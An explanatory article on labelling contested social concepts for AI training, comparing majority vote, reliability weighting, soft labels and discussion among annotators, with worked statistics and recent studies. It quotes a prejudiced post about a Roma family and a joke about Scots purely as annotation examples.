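# Deliberative annotation: labelling contested social concepts by discussion instead of majority vote

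## How are labels usually made, and what does a majority vote assume?

Deliberative annotation is a way of labelling data for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which people discuss the examples before they settle the labels. A label might mark a social media post as "hateful" or a chatbot's answer as "safe". AI developers train systems on some of the labelled examples and test them on others. The people who attach the labels, called annotators, may be crowd workers who take small paid tasks through an online platform, employees of a developer or an outsourcing firm, subject experts, or members of a community that the system will affect.

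Usually, several annotators label each example on their own, and a majority vote reduces their answers to one label. In deliberative annotation, participants also discuss their reasons, and they often rewrite the label definitions as they go. Other researchers instead keep the spread of answers as a soft label (60% "harmful", 40% "not harmful"). Many of them hold that differing labels can all be valid, a view called perspectivism.

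The choice between discussion and majority vote matters for labels such as "harmful", "toxic" or "stereotype", where careful people give different answers to the same example. It hardly matters for much other data. If five people look for a bicycle in a photograph, they will nearly always agree.

### From a post to a stored label

Suppose a company wants software to find harmful posts on a social network. Someone on its staff first writes a label scheme, which is the list of categories with the definitions and examples that annotators will apply. In this scheme, a post is "harmful" if it attacks or demeans people because of their ethnicity, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation, and "not harmful" otherwise.

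Writing such a scheme already involves choices. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), a study of labelling teams that include domain experts, describes their work as a mix of principled, iterative and improvised design. Most people with an interest in those choices take no part in making them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count labelling among the stages of AI development that involve a group decision, whether or not anyone treats it as one. They point out that affected people who never annotate may still have views on which labels to use, who should supply them and how far to trust each source.

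One post reads: "A Roma family has moved in next door. Time to buy a better lock for the shed." It contains no slur or direct insult. The platform shows it to five annotators, who cannot see each other's answers. Two mark it harmful because the joke only works for a reader who already thinks of Roma people as thieves. The other three mark it not harmful. One doesn't know the stereotype and reads the post as a remark about moving house. Another recognises the prejudice but thinks the word "attacks" in the definition means something stronger. The third is tired and has clicked through forty posts in ten minutes.

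Software counts three votes to two and labels the post "not harmful", usually recorded as a 0. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, or rationales, so the dataset doesn't show which answers were careful and which one came from a tired annotator. Unless the company keeps the five separate answers, the 3–2 split is lost too. The 0 becomes the post's ground truth, the label that developers treat as correct.

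The most direct use of such labels is to train a classifier, a program that sorts new posts into the same categories. During training, the classifier outputs a probability that a post is harmful, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier to bring that probability closer to the stored label. The procedure treats the 0 on the post about the shed as just as certain as the 0 on a soup recipe that all five annotators judged harmless. If the classifier at first gives the post about the shed a high probability of harm, training lowers it. If the post is in the test set instead, flagging it counts as an error.

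Safety tests and preference training for chatbots also depend on labels. In a safety test, developers give a language model a set of prompts, and people mark each answer safe or unsafe. Sometimes another model marks the answers, after developers have checked it against people's labels. The tested model's score is the share of its answers marked unsafe. In preference training, annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If most annotators find a joke about Roma neighbours harmless and prefer the answer that contains it because it is funnier, the language model learns to make more such jokes.

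### How researchers settle disagreements

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed annotation in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language. They searched papers from the field's main venues for keywords such as "human evaluation", then used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, including the method for settling conflicting answers.

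| Method | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Consensus discussion | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Expert adjudication | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Third annotator | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Soft labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Votes weighted by reliability | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Other or mixed | 1.8% | 2.6% |

In expert adjudication, a designated expert looks at the conflicting answers and decides on the label. In a consensus discussion, the annotators talk until they agree on a label. The large first row mixes papers that had nothing to settle, because one person labelled each item or the researchers averaged ratings, with papers that settled conflicts but didn't describe how.

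Of the 464 tasks from 2022–2025 with a stated method, 49% used majority vote, 23% consensus discussion, 9% expert adjudication and 2% soft labels. In the earlier period, 62% used voting and 13% used discussion. Discussion may have become more common, but the earlier figure comes from only 23 tasks, too few for the significance test that Kunilovskaya and colleagues applied to larger categories. The language model used for extraction also made errors, matching the researchers' own labels on this question about 80% of the time.

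These figures cover all of NLP, including grammar and translation. The survey also gives figures for papers on subjective language and social meaning, including hate speech and bias, but only for tasks in which annotators gave ratings on a scale. Half of these tasks used majority voting and a quarter kept label distributions, while discussion and expert adjudication were rare. These shares must be based on few tasks, since the whole corpus contains only 14 with soft labels. The researchers used discussion for their own reference data. Two people annotated each of 41 papers independently, discussed their differences, and brought in a third person where they could not agree.

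### How much do annotators agree?

Raw percentage agreement can mislead badly when one label is rare, as "unsafe" usually is. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 chatbot answers. Each marks 10 as unsafe, but only 4 of those are the same answers. They agree on 88 answers, because both marked 84 as safe, but they disagree on 12 of the 16 that at least one of them marked unsafe.

But two people who each marked 10 answers at random would also agree most of the time. Both would say "unsafe" on about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the answers and "safe" on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

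kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the same two annotators had each marked 50 answers unsafe and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. The lower figure is a fairer description of their actual labels, because both annotators marked only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them thought unsafe.

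Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of annotators. They can be very low even when annotators usually agree. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked whether papers stated their annotators' country of origin, their annotators agreed 88.7% of the time, yet alpha was −0.05, because almost no paper stated it and so a few mismatches had a large effect on the result. A very low value on very skewed labels is therefore weak evidence of a real dispute.

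On social concepts, though, agreement is often low even without such a quirk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the details of Haber and colleagues' 2023 dataset of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. Fourteen screened and trained annotators labelled 15,000 comments, with three annotators per comment and extensive guidelines to apply regardless of their personal beliefs. All three agreed on whether a comment was an attack in 49.4% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.314. Three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so a vote can label every comment, but on about half of them it overrules one of the three annotators.

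### Mistakes and contested concepts

Kappa measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues surveyed the reasons annotators might disagree when labelling online toxicity. They write that most earlier research assumed each comment has one correct label and used a majority vote in the hope of finding it. They propose separating disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that remains.

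The three "not harmful" votes on the shed post show why the split is useful. Rest would probably change the tired annotator's answer, and a sentence of background might change the answer of the annotator who didn't know about the prejudice. The annotator who read "attacks" strictly has a point about the definition, and a clearer one could settle that question either way. Even then, some people may still think a sly joke is harmless while others disagree. Zhang and colleagues concede that the two parts of disagreement are hard to tell apart in practice.

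The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of disputes that persist in this way in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He compared two remarks about a picture. People can dispute "This picture is painted in oils", but they use the words in the same way and know what would settle the matter. People who dispute "This picture is a work of art" often disagree about what the phrase properly covers. Gallie classed art among the essentially contested concepts, whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His other examples were democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

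Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. First, it expresses a judgement of value. Second, what it values has several parts. Third, people can rank those parts differently without talking nonsense. Fourth, new circumstances can change what the concept applies to, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Fifth, each party knows that others use the concept differently, and uses it partly to argue against their uses.

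The word "safe" fits Gallie's conditions quite well, though he did not write about it. To call a chatbot's answer safe is to approve of it. Safety covers the risk of injury, the chance of misuse, distress to the reader and insult to third parties, and a doctor, a parent and a civil-liberties lawyer could each rank these differently. An answer about drug doses that suits a nurse may not suit a fourteen-year-old. "Stereotype" fits a little less neatly, because it condemns, while Gallie had valued achievements in mind. But it is also complex, since a stereotype generalises about a group and is often false, demeaning and historically used against that group. Some people apply the word only when all of these are true, while others would apply it to a flattering generalisation or a true one.

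Gallie added two more conditions to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. All parties must trace their usage to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help sustain what that exemplar achieved. "Safe" and "stereotype" probably have no such exemplar, so they may not be essentially contested in the full sense. Annotation needs only a weaker definition, in which a concept is contested if informed people dispute its proper application. Gallie's distinction is still useful in practice, because some disputes between annotators are confusions. If one annotator is judging whether a text insults anybody and another is judging whether it repeats a prejudice, using two separate labels may resolve the dispute.

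Gallie's main illustration resembles a majority vote. He imagined a championship with no points or referees, in which each team has its own style of play. The team with the largest and loudest crowd counts as the "effective" champion for the moment. The other crowds admit this but still believe that their own team plays best, so counting supporters doesn't settle the argument about good play. Gallie's view is also awkward for deliberation, because he thought no argument could resolve such disputes, however respectable the arguments on each side.

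### The jury theorem

The best defence of majority voting is a piece of mathematics from 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, if that chance is above one half, and if the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. The advantage grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. (The group must have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

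For five voters the calculation is short. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. If each voter is right with probability p, the chance of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick the three or four voters who get it right. With p = 0.7 the result is about 84%, and with twenty-five voters it would be about 98%. This is a remarkable return on a few extra clicks, and it explains why buying five mediocre labels can be better than buying one good one. With p = 0.4 the same formula gives about 32%, and twenty-five voters bring it down to about 15%. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have.

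Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same guidelines and often share a language and a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such common causes as the main objection to Condorcet's version of the jury theorem, which assumes that votes are independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that five annotators all label the same 70% of posts correctly and mislabel the other 30%, which contain a coded insult that none of them knows. Their majority vote is then right 70% of the time, no better than one annotator.

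A majority vote can also make some labels worse even when annotators' average accuracy is above one half. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on plain posts and 40% of the time on veiled ones, and one post in four is veiled. Their overall accuracy is 70%. A vote of five raises accuracy on the plain posts to 94% but lowers it on the veiled posts to 32%. Overall accuracy still rises to about 79%, which hides the decline on veiled posts.

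The first premise, that a correct answer exists, matters most for contested concepts. That answer must exist independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a convention settled beforehand is enough, and that the premise does not require grand moral facts. A label scheme can be such a convention. If the company's guide had included the rule "a hint that an ethnic group is criminal counts as harmful", the shed post would have a correct label under the scheme, and a vote would be a sensible way to find it. The vote would not show whether the rule itself is a good one.

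Labelling often goes wrong because nobody has specified exactly what the question means. "Is this post harmful?" might mean whether the annotator minds it, whether most users would mind it, whether it hurts the people it is about, or whether the rules forbid it. Each version may well have a correct answer, but if five annotators each answer a different version without saying so, a majority vote can't be used to settle any of them.

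### Weighting the votes

Plain voting treats careless and careful annotators alike. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known remedy in 1979. Their model starts with provisional labels, such as the majority answers. It then estimates how often each annotator says "harmful" when the provisional label is "harmful" and when it is not. Next it recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This produces a probability that each post is harmful, and the more probable label usually goes into the dataset.

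The weights can overturn a large majority. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "harmful" and five who are each right 60% of the time say "not harmful", with no prior reason to favour either label. The single vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for "harmful", while the five votes together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, for "not harmful", so "harmful" wins narrowly.

Weighting votes by reliability deals well with tired annotators and spammers, but it keeps the first premise. The Dawid-Skene model treats the true label as a hidden fact about the post and every answer as a more or less noisy reading of that fact. It can estimate who is reliable only by comparing annotators with the emerging consensus. If Roma annotators regularly mark posts like the one about the shed as harmful and the rest of a large pool does not, the model will usually treat the Roma annotators' labels as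 false alarms and give less weight to their next "harmful" label. Such weighting is rare in NLP. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found reliability-weighted votes in 2 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022–2025.

### When groups see different things

Suppose that 20% of a pool of annotators belong to the group that a post targets. All of them see harm in the post, and none of the other annotators do. Every annotator is careful and would give the same answer if asked again. A company draws five annotators at random and takes a majority vote. About 33% of such panels have no member of the targeted group, 41% have one and 20% have two, and all of these panels label the post "not harmful". The remaining 6% label it "harmful".

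Adding annotators makes this worse. With panels of twenty-five, "harmful" wins about once in 2,700 draws. As Condorcet would predict, the vote is now an excellent guide to what most of the pool would say, but whether it finds harm to the people the item is about still depends mainly on who was in the pool. The stored 0 doesn't show which of these two questions it answers.

Real groups do not show the all-or-nothing split described above. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, measured how groups differ, using ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan by 16,221 crowd workers in the United States. Each comment had about five ratings. Respondents rated how toxic a comment was and said whether it should stay up, should come down, or depended on context. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. On comments that divided opinion, groups differed modestly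 in the estimated chance that a respondent would ask for removal: 33% for women and 30% for men; 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31% for others; and 35% for Black and 39% for Asian respondents.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. They drew pools of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix and, for each comment the pool had rated, let one randomly chosen member decide whether to remove it. For each group, they calculated how much this reduced the average toxicity of the remaining comments, using that group's own ratings. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In a pool that matched the US population, Black and LGB users still got the smallest reductions.

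Even when a majority of five moderators decided each comment, LGB respondents got less protection than others until they made up roughly 70% of the pool, and Black respondents got less than white respondents until they made up roughly 60%. With LGB people at 10% of the pool, their toxicity reduction was 5.9 percentage points smaller than other people's, and at 90% it was 2.9 points larger. The make-up of the pool mattered far more under a rule that removes a comment if any one of five moderators objects. Under that rule, the same change moved the gap from 13.8 points against LGB respondents to 18.6 points in their favour.

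Small groups did not always lose out. Asian respondents got slightly more protection than white respondents even when only 10% of the pool was Asian. A group's protection seems to depend on how its standards differ from everyone else's, as well as on its size.

This is good evidence that the make-up of a pool changes whom the labels serve, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is on any real platform. The respondents were not professional moderators, and the dataset was designed to include many comments that divide people. The majority-of-five results also depend on a statistical model that filled in answers respondents never gave. In a check on the most toxic comments, the filled-in answers reproduced 69% to 81% of the real differences between groups, so the simulation may understate them.

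### What voting does well

Majority voting is still a defensible default. Five labels on each of 10,000 posts, at half a minute per label, take about 420 hours of work, which a platform can spread over hundreds of people in an afternoon. If the five people labelling each post discussed it for five minutes instead, the work would take about 4,200 hours, and all five would have to be free at the same time. A vote is also easy to check, because anyone who has the separate answers can recount them and get the same label, whereas the outcome of a discussion depends on who took part and how it went.

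There is little to discuss on many items. Although Chen and Lee's data lean towards contested comments, respondents agreed unanimously on whether to remove 54,910 of the 102,463 comments, and in most of those cases nobody wanted the comment taken down.

Voting separately also keeps annotators from influencing each other. They can't defer to the most confident speaker or follow the first opinion voiced, and one person's misreading affects only one vote. Their answers are still more alike when they share a background. Discussion gives up some of this independence in the hope of better-informed judgements, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gain should usually outweigh the loss, but not always. With voting, a team can also keep the five answers to the shed post along with the label 0, and later count them by another rule or decide not to merge them at all.

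## Why discuss labels when every separate answer could be kept?

A company that distrusts majority votes can store all five answers to the post about the Roma family and the shed, with a code for each annotator, instead of organising a discussion. Storing them costs almost nothing extra, and whoever uses the data can decide how to interpret the disagreement.

Perspectivists defend this practice because they treat variation between annotators as information. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, add that the usual merging of answers confuses two meanings of "bias". If the average answer counts as the truth, anyone far from it is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator who alone sees the insult in the shed post may know more than the others, in which case the average answer is the one that reflects prejudice.

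### Training on a split answer

A classifier can learn directly from a soft label. The usual method is cross-entropy, a penalty that compares the classifier's probabilities with the stored ones. For the shed post, which 40% of annotators marked harmful and 60% did not, the penalty is

−0.4 × ln(q) − 0.6 × ln(1 − q)

where q is the classifier's probability that the post is harmful and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.4. If q drops to 0.1, it rises to 0.98. After a majority vote the stored label would be a plain "not harmful", and the penalty would be −ln(1 − q), which is 0.51 at q = 0.4, 0.11 at q = 0.1 and close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain. Training on the vote therefore pushes the classifier towards certainty, while training on the soft label pulls it towards the annotators' own split.

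A soft label records only how many people disagreed. If two of five annotators call a comment an insult, the label records 40%, whether they were Roma annotators who recognised the insult or people who clicked at random. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a designer who has to make a decision also needs to know who disagrees and why.

### Predicting each annotator

Jury learning lets a developer choose whose ratings decide the verdict on a comment. Like a film recommender, the software uses each annotator's past ratings and self-reported groups to predict how that person would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men spread evenly over four ethnic groups. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this process 100 times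 and takes the median verdict.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a model given only the annotators' demographic groups and to 0.61 for the full model, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual rather than the group.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. These juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, usually rounded to 14%. This difference reflects both the new panel and a new model, because the standard classifier was a different model trained on aggregated labels, but it is often quoted as the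 effect of changing the panel alone. The changed verdicts were on more divisive comments, where two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time, against 37% on the rest.

This system predicts each juror's answer separately, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the deliberation that real juries engage in.

### How well can systems predict disagreement?

A public competition in 2025 tested how well systems can predict people's separate answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. Two datasets covered irony and sarcasm in short exchanges. The other two covered paraphrase (whether two questions mean the same thing) and inference (whether one statement follows from another). Teams could predict the distribution of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both. The table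 gives the errors for individual answers. The baseline always predicted the most frequent label in the training data.

| Dataset | Annotators | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (yes or no) | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm (scale of 1 to 6) | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Inference (three categories) | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrase (scale of −5 to 5) | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |

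For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong answers. For the two scales, it is the average distance from the annotator's real rating, divided by the length of the scale.

The large improvements came on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each answer in writing, and the best systems on those datasets used the explanations. The irony dataset is the closest match to labelling contested posts, because about five crowd workers answered a yes-or-no question about each item, and the workers varied between items. Only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline on the irony dataset.

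Systems predicted the overall split on irony somewhat better. The best system's estimate of the share of annotators who said "ironic" was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that predicted the same split for every item. Some of that error is unavoidable with so few answers. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five chosen at random will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average.

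Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues point out, so the competition didn't test predictions about strangers. That matters because the winning system benefited greatly from examples of a person's earlier answers and hardly at all from demographic details. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that used a general-purpose reasoning model, with no training on the task, to predict each annotator's answer. It beat the baseline on only two of the four datasets, and on irony it was wrong 43% of the time, against 30% for the baseline. The model was a mid-sized one from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models released since.

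Better models will probably narrow these gaps, but even a model that predicted every annotator's answers perfectly would reproduce their slips and misunderstandings along with their considered views. Four arguments for discussion start from this limitation.

### Disagreement has different causes

One argument is that discussion separates mistakes from real disagreement. Its first premise is that different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

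- **Error:** the annotator didn't follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't settle the case.
- **Impossibility:** the item itself lacks the necessary information.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs.
- **Identity:** the wrong kind of annotator is answering, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences.

Retraining annotators may correct their errors, but it won't clarify an ambiguous instruction. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though the task was probably unclear.

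The second premise is that annotators can often explain the cause of a disagreement that isn't clear from their answers alone. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. They also describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If only the answers were stored, both cases would look like differences of opinion.

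A sceptic can accept both premises and still see no need for annotators to discuss their labels. The company could show annotators the same post a few weeks later, and anyone who changes their answer has probably made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues recommend this repeat labelling, but it is very rare. They cite a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in NLP. Annotators could flag many of the impossible items with a "cannot tell" button, and asking for written reasons would reveal more.

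This objection holds for slips, but less well for missing context. An annotator who has never heard the stereotype that Roma people are thieves will give the same answer next month. Their written reason might reveal the gap, but someone who knows the stereotype has to read it and reply, and that exchange is already a small discussion, even if it is all in writing.

### One correction can settle many labels

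Discussion can also repair the label scheme. Suppose 300 of the company's 10,000 posts hint at a prejudice without stating it. As with the shed post, annotators will split over whether a hint is an "attack". Keeping every answer would record hundreds of disagreements with the same cause. If annotators discuss one such post and add a rule about hints, they can apply it to the other 299.

The argument depends on gaps in a scheme recurring and on annotators being well placed to find them. Both assumptions are reasonable, because nobody who drafts a definition can foresee every post, and the people who apply it meet the awkward cases first. Harvey and colleagues give another reason to care about the scheme. They treat annotation as measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument, applies it and checks the readings. The label scheme is the main part of the instrument. If all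 the annotators misread it in the same way, they will agree closely but measure the wrong thing, and neither a vote nor a soft label will reveal the mistake.

A team that changes its scheme until people agree may lose sight of what it wanted to measure. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a study of gender stereotyping in trial transcripts. Interruptions made it hard for the researchers to decide whether to code an exchange once or three times. They chose to code larger blocks of text because that would raise agreement. A remark about a woman's sexual desires that came up several times in one exchange then counted only once, although the interviewee acknowledged that hearing it repeatedly has a greater impact.

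New rules can also hide a real dispute. If careful people disagree about whether a sly joke is harmful, a rule that hints always count as harmful will make the labels consistent, but the dataset will show no more of the disagreement than it would after a majority vote. A team can reduce this risk by keeping the original answers alongside the labels reached through discussion and recording why it changed the scheme.

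### Knowledge that doesn't fit the form

A third argument for discussion is that some annotators know things that bear on the label, such as the history of an insult or how speakers of a dialect use a word, and can share them. An answer form has room only for what its designer expected. Someone who recognises a coded insult can click "harmful", but the click doesn't record what they know, so it counts the same as an uninformed click. In a discussion, that person can explain the insult to the other four annotators.

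There is good evidence that such information changes answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which annotators judged possible hate speech differently after learning the author's probable race or dialect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a study of a conflict zone where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%, and says that only deliberation among local experts could resolve it. "Only" is too strong, since a high rate of disagreement doesn't show that a good glossary would have failed.

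The most serious alternative to discussion is better recruitment. If Roma annotators understand posts about Roma people best, the company could send them those posts and count their separate answers. Munir and colleagues themselves cite evidence that volunteers with direct experience of a subject label it more accurately than paid crowd workers. Jury learning automates this approach by varying the make-up of the jury with the comment. In Gordon and colleagues' example, the hashtag #metoo adds six women to the jury and #blm adds six Black jurors.

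Recruiting annotators with relevant knowledge works well when someone can tell in advance what knowledge a post requires, which is easy when the post has a hashtag. But a coded insult is meant to look innocent, so software that searches for keywords may never send it to the people who would recognise it. Discussion can bring out knowledge that nobody thought to recruit for, provided that at least one person in the group has it and the others listen. However, groups often follow the majority or the most confident speaker instead.

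### A say in the definition

The last argument is that people who must live under a rule have some claim to help make it, which would hold even if discussion made no label more accurate. Labels for "harmful" or "safe" help decide what people may post and what a chatbot will tell them. Annotators who can only choose a label have no part in defining "harmful", even if the company keeps every answer.

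Data workers have an additional claim, because a bad definition can cost them money. Munir and colleagues report that workers who fear losing their pay often suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. This is a problem for perspectivism, because if annotators answer this way, a dataset that keeps every answer records guesses about the client instead of the annotators' own views.

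Discussion doesn't automatically remove that pressure, and people invited to a workshop have little power if the company can ignore the result. Taking part is also work, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting the views of minority groups can burden them unduly, especially when the resulting system brings them no comparable benefit. A handful of participants also can't speak for everyone in their community.

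Supporters sometimes add that the public will more readily accept decisions that ordinary people helped make. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this claim on 93 US Facebook users. Each participant saw four moderation decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose divisive posts and decided at random whether to present each as kept or removed. Participants rated the process on five questions, such as whether it was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it, for a total between 5 and 25.

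Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best. The panels' 1.0-point lead over contractors was too small to distinguish from chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more, as scores differed by about 7.4 points between those who disagreed most and those who agreed most. In their comments, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, but 42% said in some form that groups are more trustworthy or impartial than individuals.

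These results are evidence against the idea that a jury of ordinary users will win over people who dislike a decision. They are weaker evidence against discussion, since Pan and colleagues regard both the expert panel and the jury as deliberative. The experiment also did not test whether people should have a say. Nobody in it helped to write a definition. The participants were bystanders who read short descriptions, and the imaginary juries only judged single posts under Facebook's existing rules.

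### Voting on the criteria or on the label

Voting can produce a contradiction even when annotators agree on a definition, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose a team decides that a text is a stereotype if it generalises about a group and the generalisation is socially established. Three annotators read the sentence "My new accountant is Scottish, so at least he won't waste my money."

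| | Does it generalise about a group? | Is the generalisation socially established? | Is it a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three annotators apply the definition correctly to their own answers. But each criterion passes by two votes to one, so a vote on the criteria labels the text a stereotype, while a vote on the label itself gives "not a stereotype", also by two to one.

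A company that stores only the final answers will record a soft label of 33% "stereotype" and miss the conflict. If it also stores each person's answers to the two criteria, it can find the conflict without discussion, but it won't know why Ben and Cleo answered as they did.

In a discussion, Ben might say that he grew up in a country where nobody jokes about thrifty Scots. Ana and Cleo can show him that the belief is widespread in Britain. If he changes his answer, two of the three now call the text a stereotype, and both ways of voting give the same result. Cleo knows the belief, but she thinks the sentence is about one accountant. Discussing her objection shows that the team's definition doesn't specify whether an implied generalisation counts.

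Ben might also reply that the classifier is for users in his own country, where the belief isn't established. That is a fair point, because the definition doesn't specify where a generalisation must be established. If Ben and Cleo both keep their views after hearing everything, the table doesn't change and the team still needs a decision rule. Voting on the criteria gives a label that follows from stated reasons, which the team can reuse on similar texts, but it also labels this text a stereotype when two of the three annotators think it isn't one. Voting on the label avoids that, but leaves the outcome without a set of reasons that a majority accepts. Choosing the rule before anyone answers is better, because otherwise whoever runs the session can determine the label by choosing how to count the votes.

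### When a system needs one answer

The main practical objection to keeping every answer is that many systems have to act. A platform must either leave the shed post up or take it down. Three of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees thought some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed one label for each.

A perspectivist can reply that the decision can wait. With soft labels, a children's app could hide posts that 20% of annotators find harmful, while a news archive could set its threshold at 80%. One agreed label doesn't allow this. But somebody must still choose each threshold, and soft labels don't determine what it should be. Researchers also tend to return to single labels when they test their systems. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that most perspectivist papers still measure success against averaged labels. Discussion has limits too, because participants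 who fail to agree will need a vote or an expert.

It would help to know when one label is a fair summary. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical way to find out. They treat the answer of annotator i to item j on occasion t as the result of several influences:

answer = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the shared reading of the item, and δᵢⱼ is the annotator's lasting disagreement with it. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's general habits, such as strictness (ρ), and temporary influences, such as tiredness (σ). If the δ terms are close to zero, it is defensible to assume a single shared truth and treat the remaining variation as error, but if they are large, a single label misrepresents what people think.

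Ordinary datasets can't separate these influences, because each person labels each item once. Chew and colleagues therefore used the inference data from the 2025 competition, in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

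The odds that an annotator departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. Part of this difference is built in, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. Yet annotators were also more likely to stand by their answers on ambiguous items, where the odds that they later rejected them were about a third lower.

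Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth, but their analysis of who accepted whose explanations is more mixed. Acceptance varied most with the judge (a variance of 1.16), and a judge who rejects many explanations may simply be strict. It varied almost as much with the item (0.94). The variance from particular pairs of people regularly accepting each other's reasoning, which would be the clearest sign of a shared reading, was only 0.23. The study had four annotators and one task that has little to do with social concepts, so it is mainly a demonstration of the method. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

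The method is still useful for deciding when to hold a discussion. If most disagreement comes from difficult items or unclear instructions, annotators may be able to resolve it by talking. If it comes from lasting differences in how people read the items, they can expect at most a label that everyone is willing to use.

### Is a single ground truth a fallacy?

Munir and colleagues reject single labels more broadly. They began with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 346 in which annotation played a substantial part. They conclude that people manufacture ground truth through choices about whom to hire, how to word the task and how to merge the answers. They argue that majority votes usually favour a Western, white and male point of view, and that agreement statistics give teams a reason to remove dissenters. They also criticise the growing practice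 of asking people to check model-generated labels, because people tend to confirm plausible ones.

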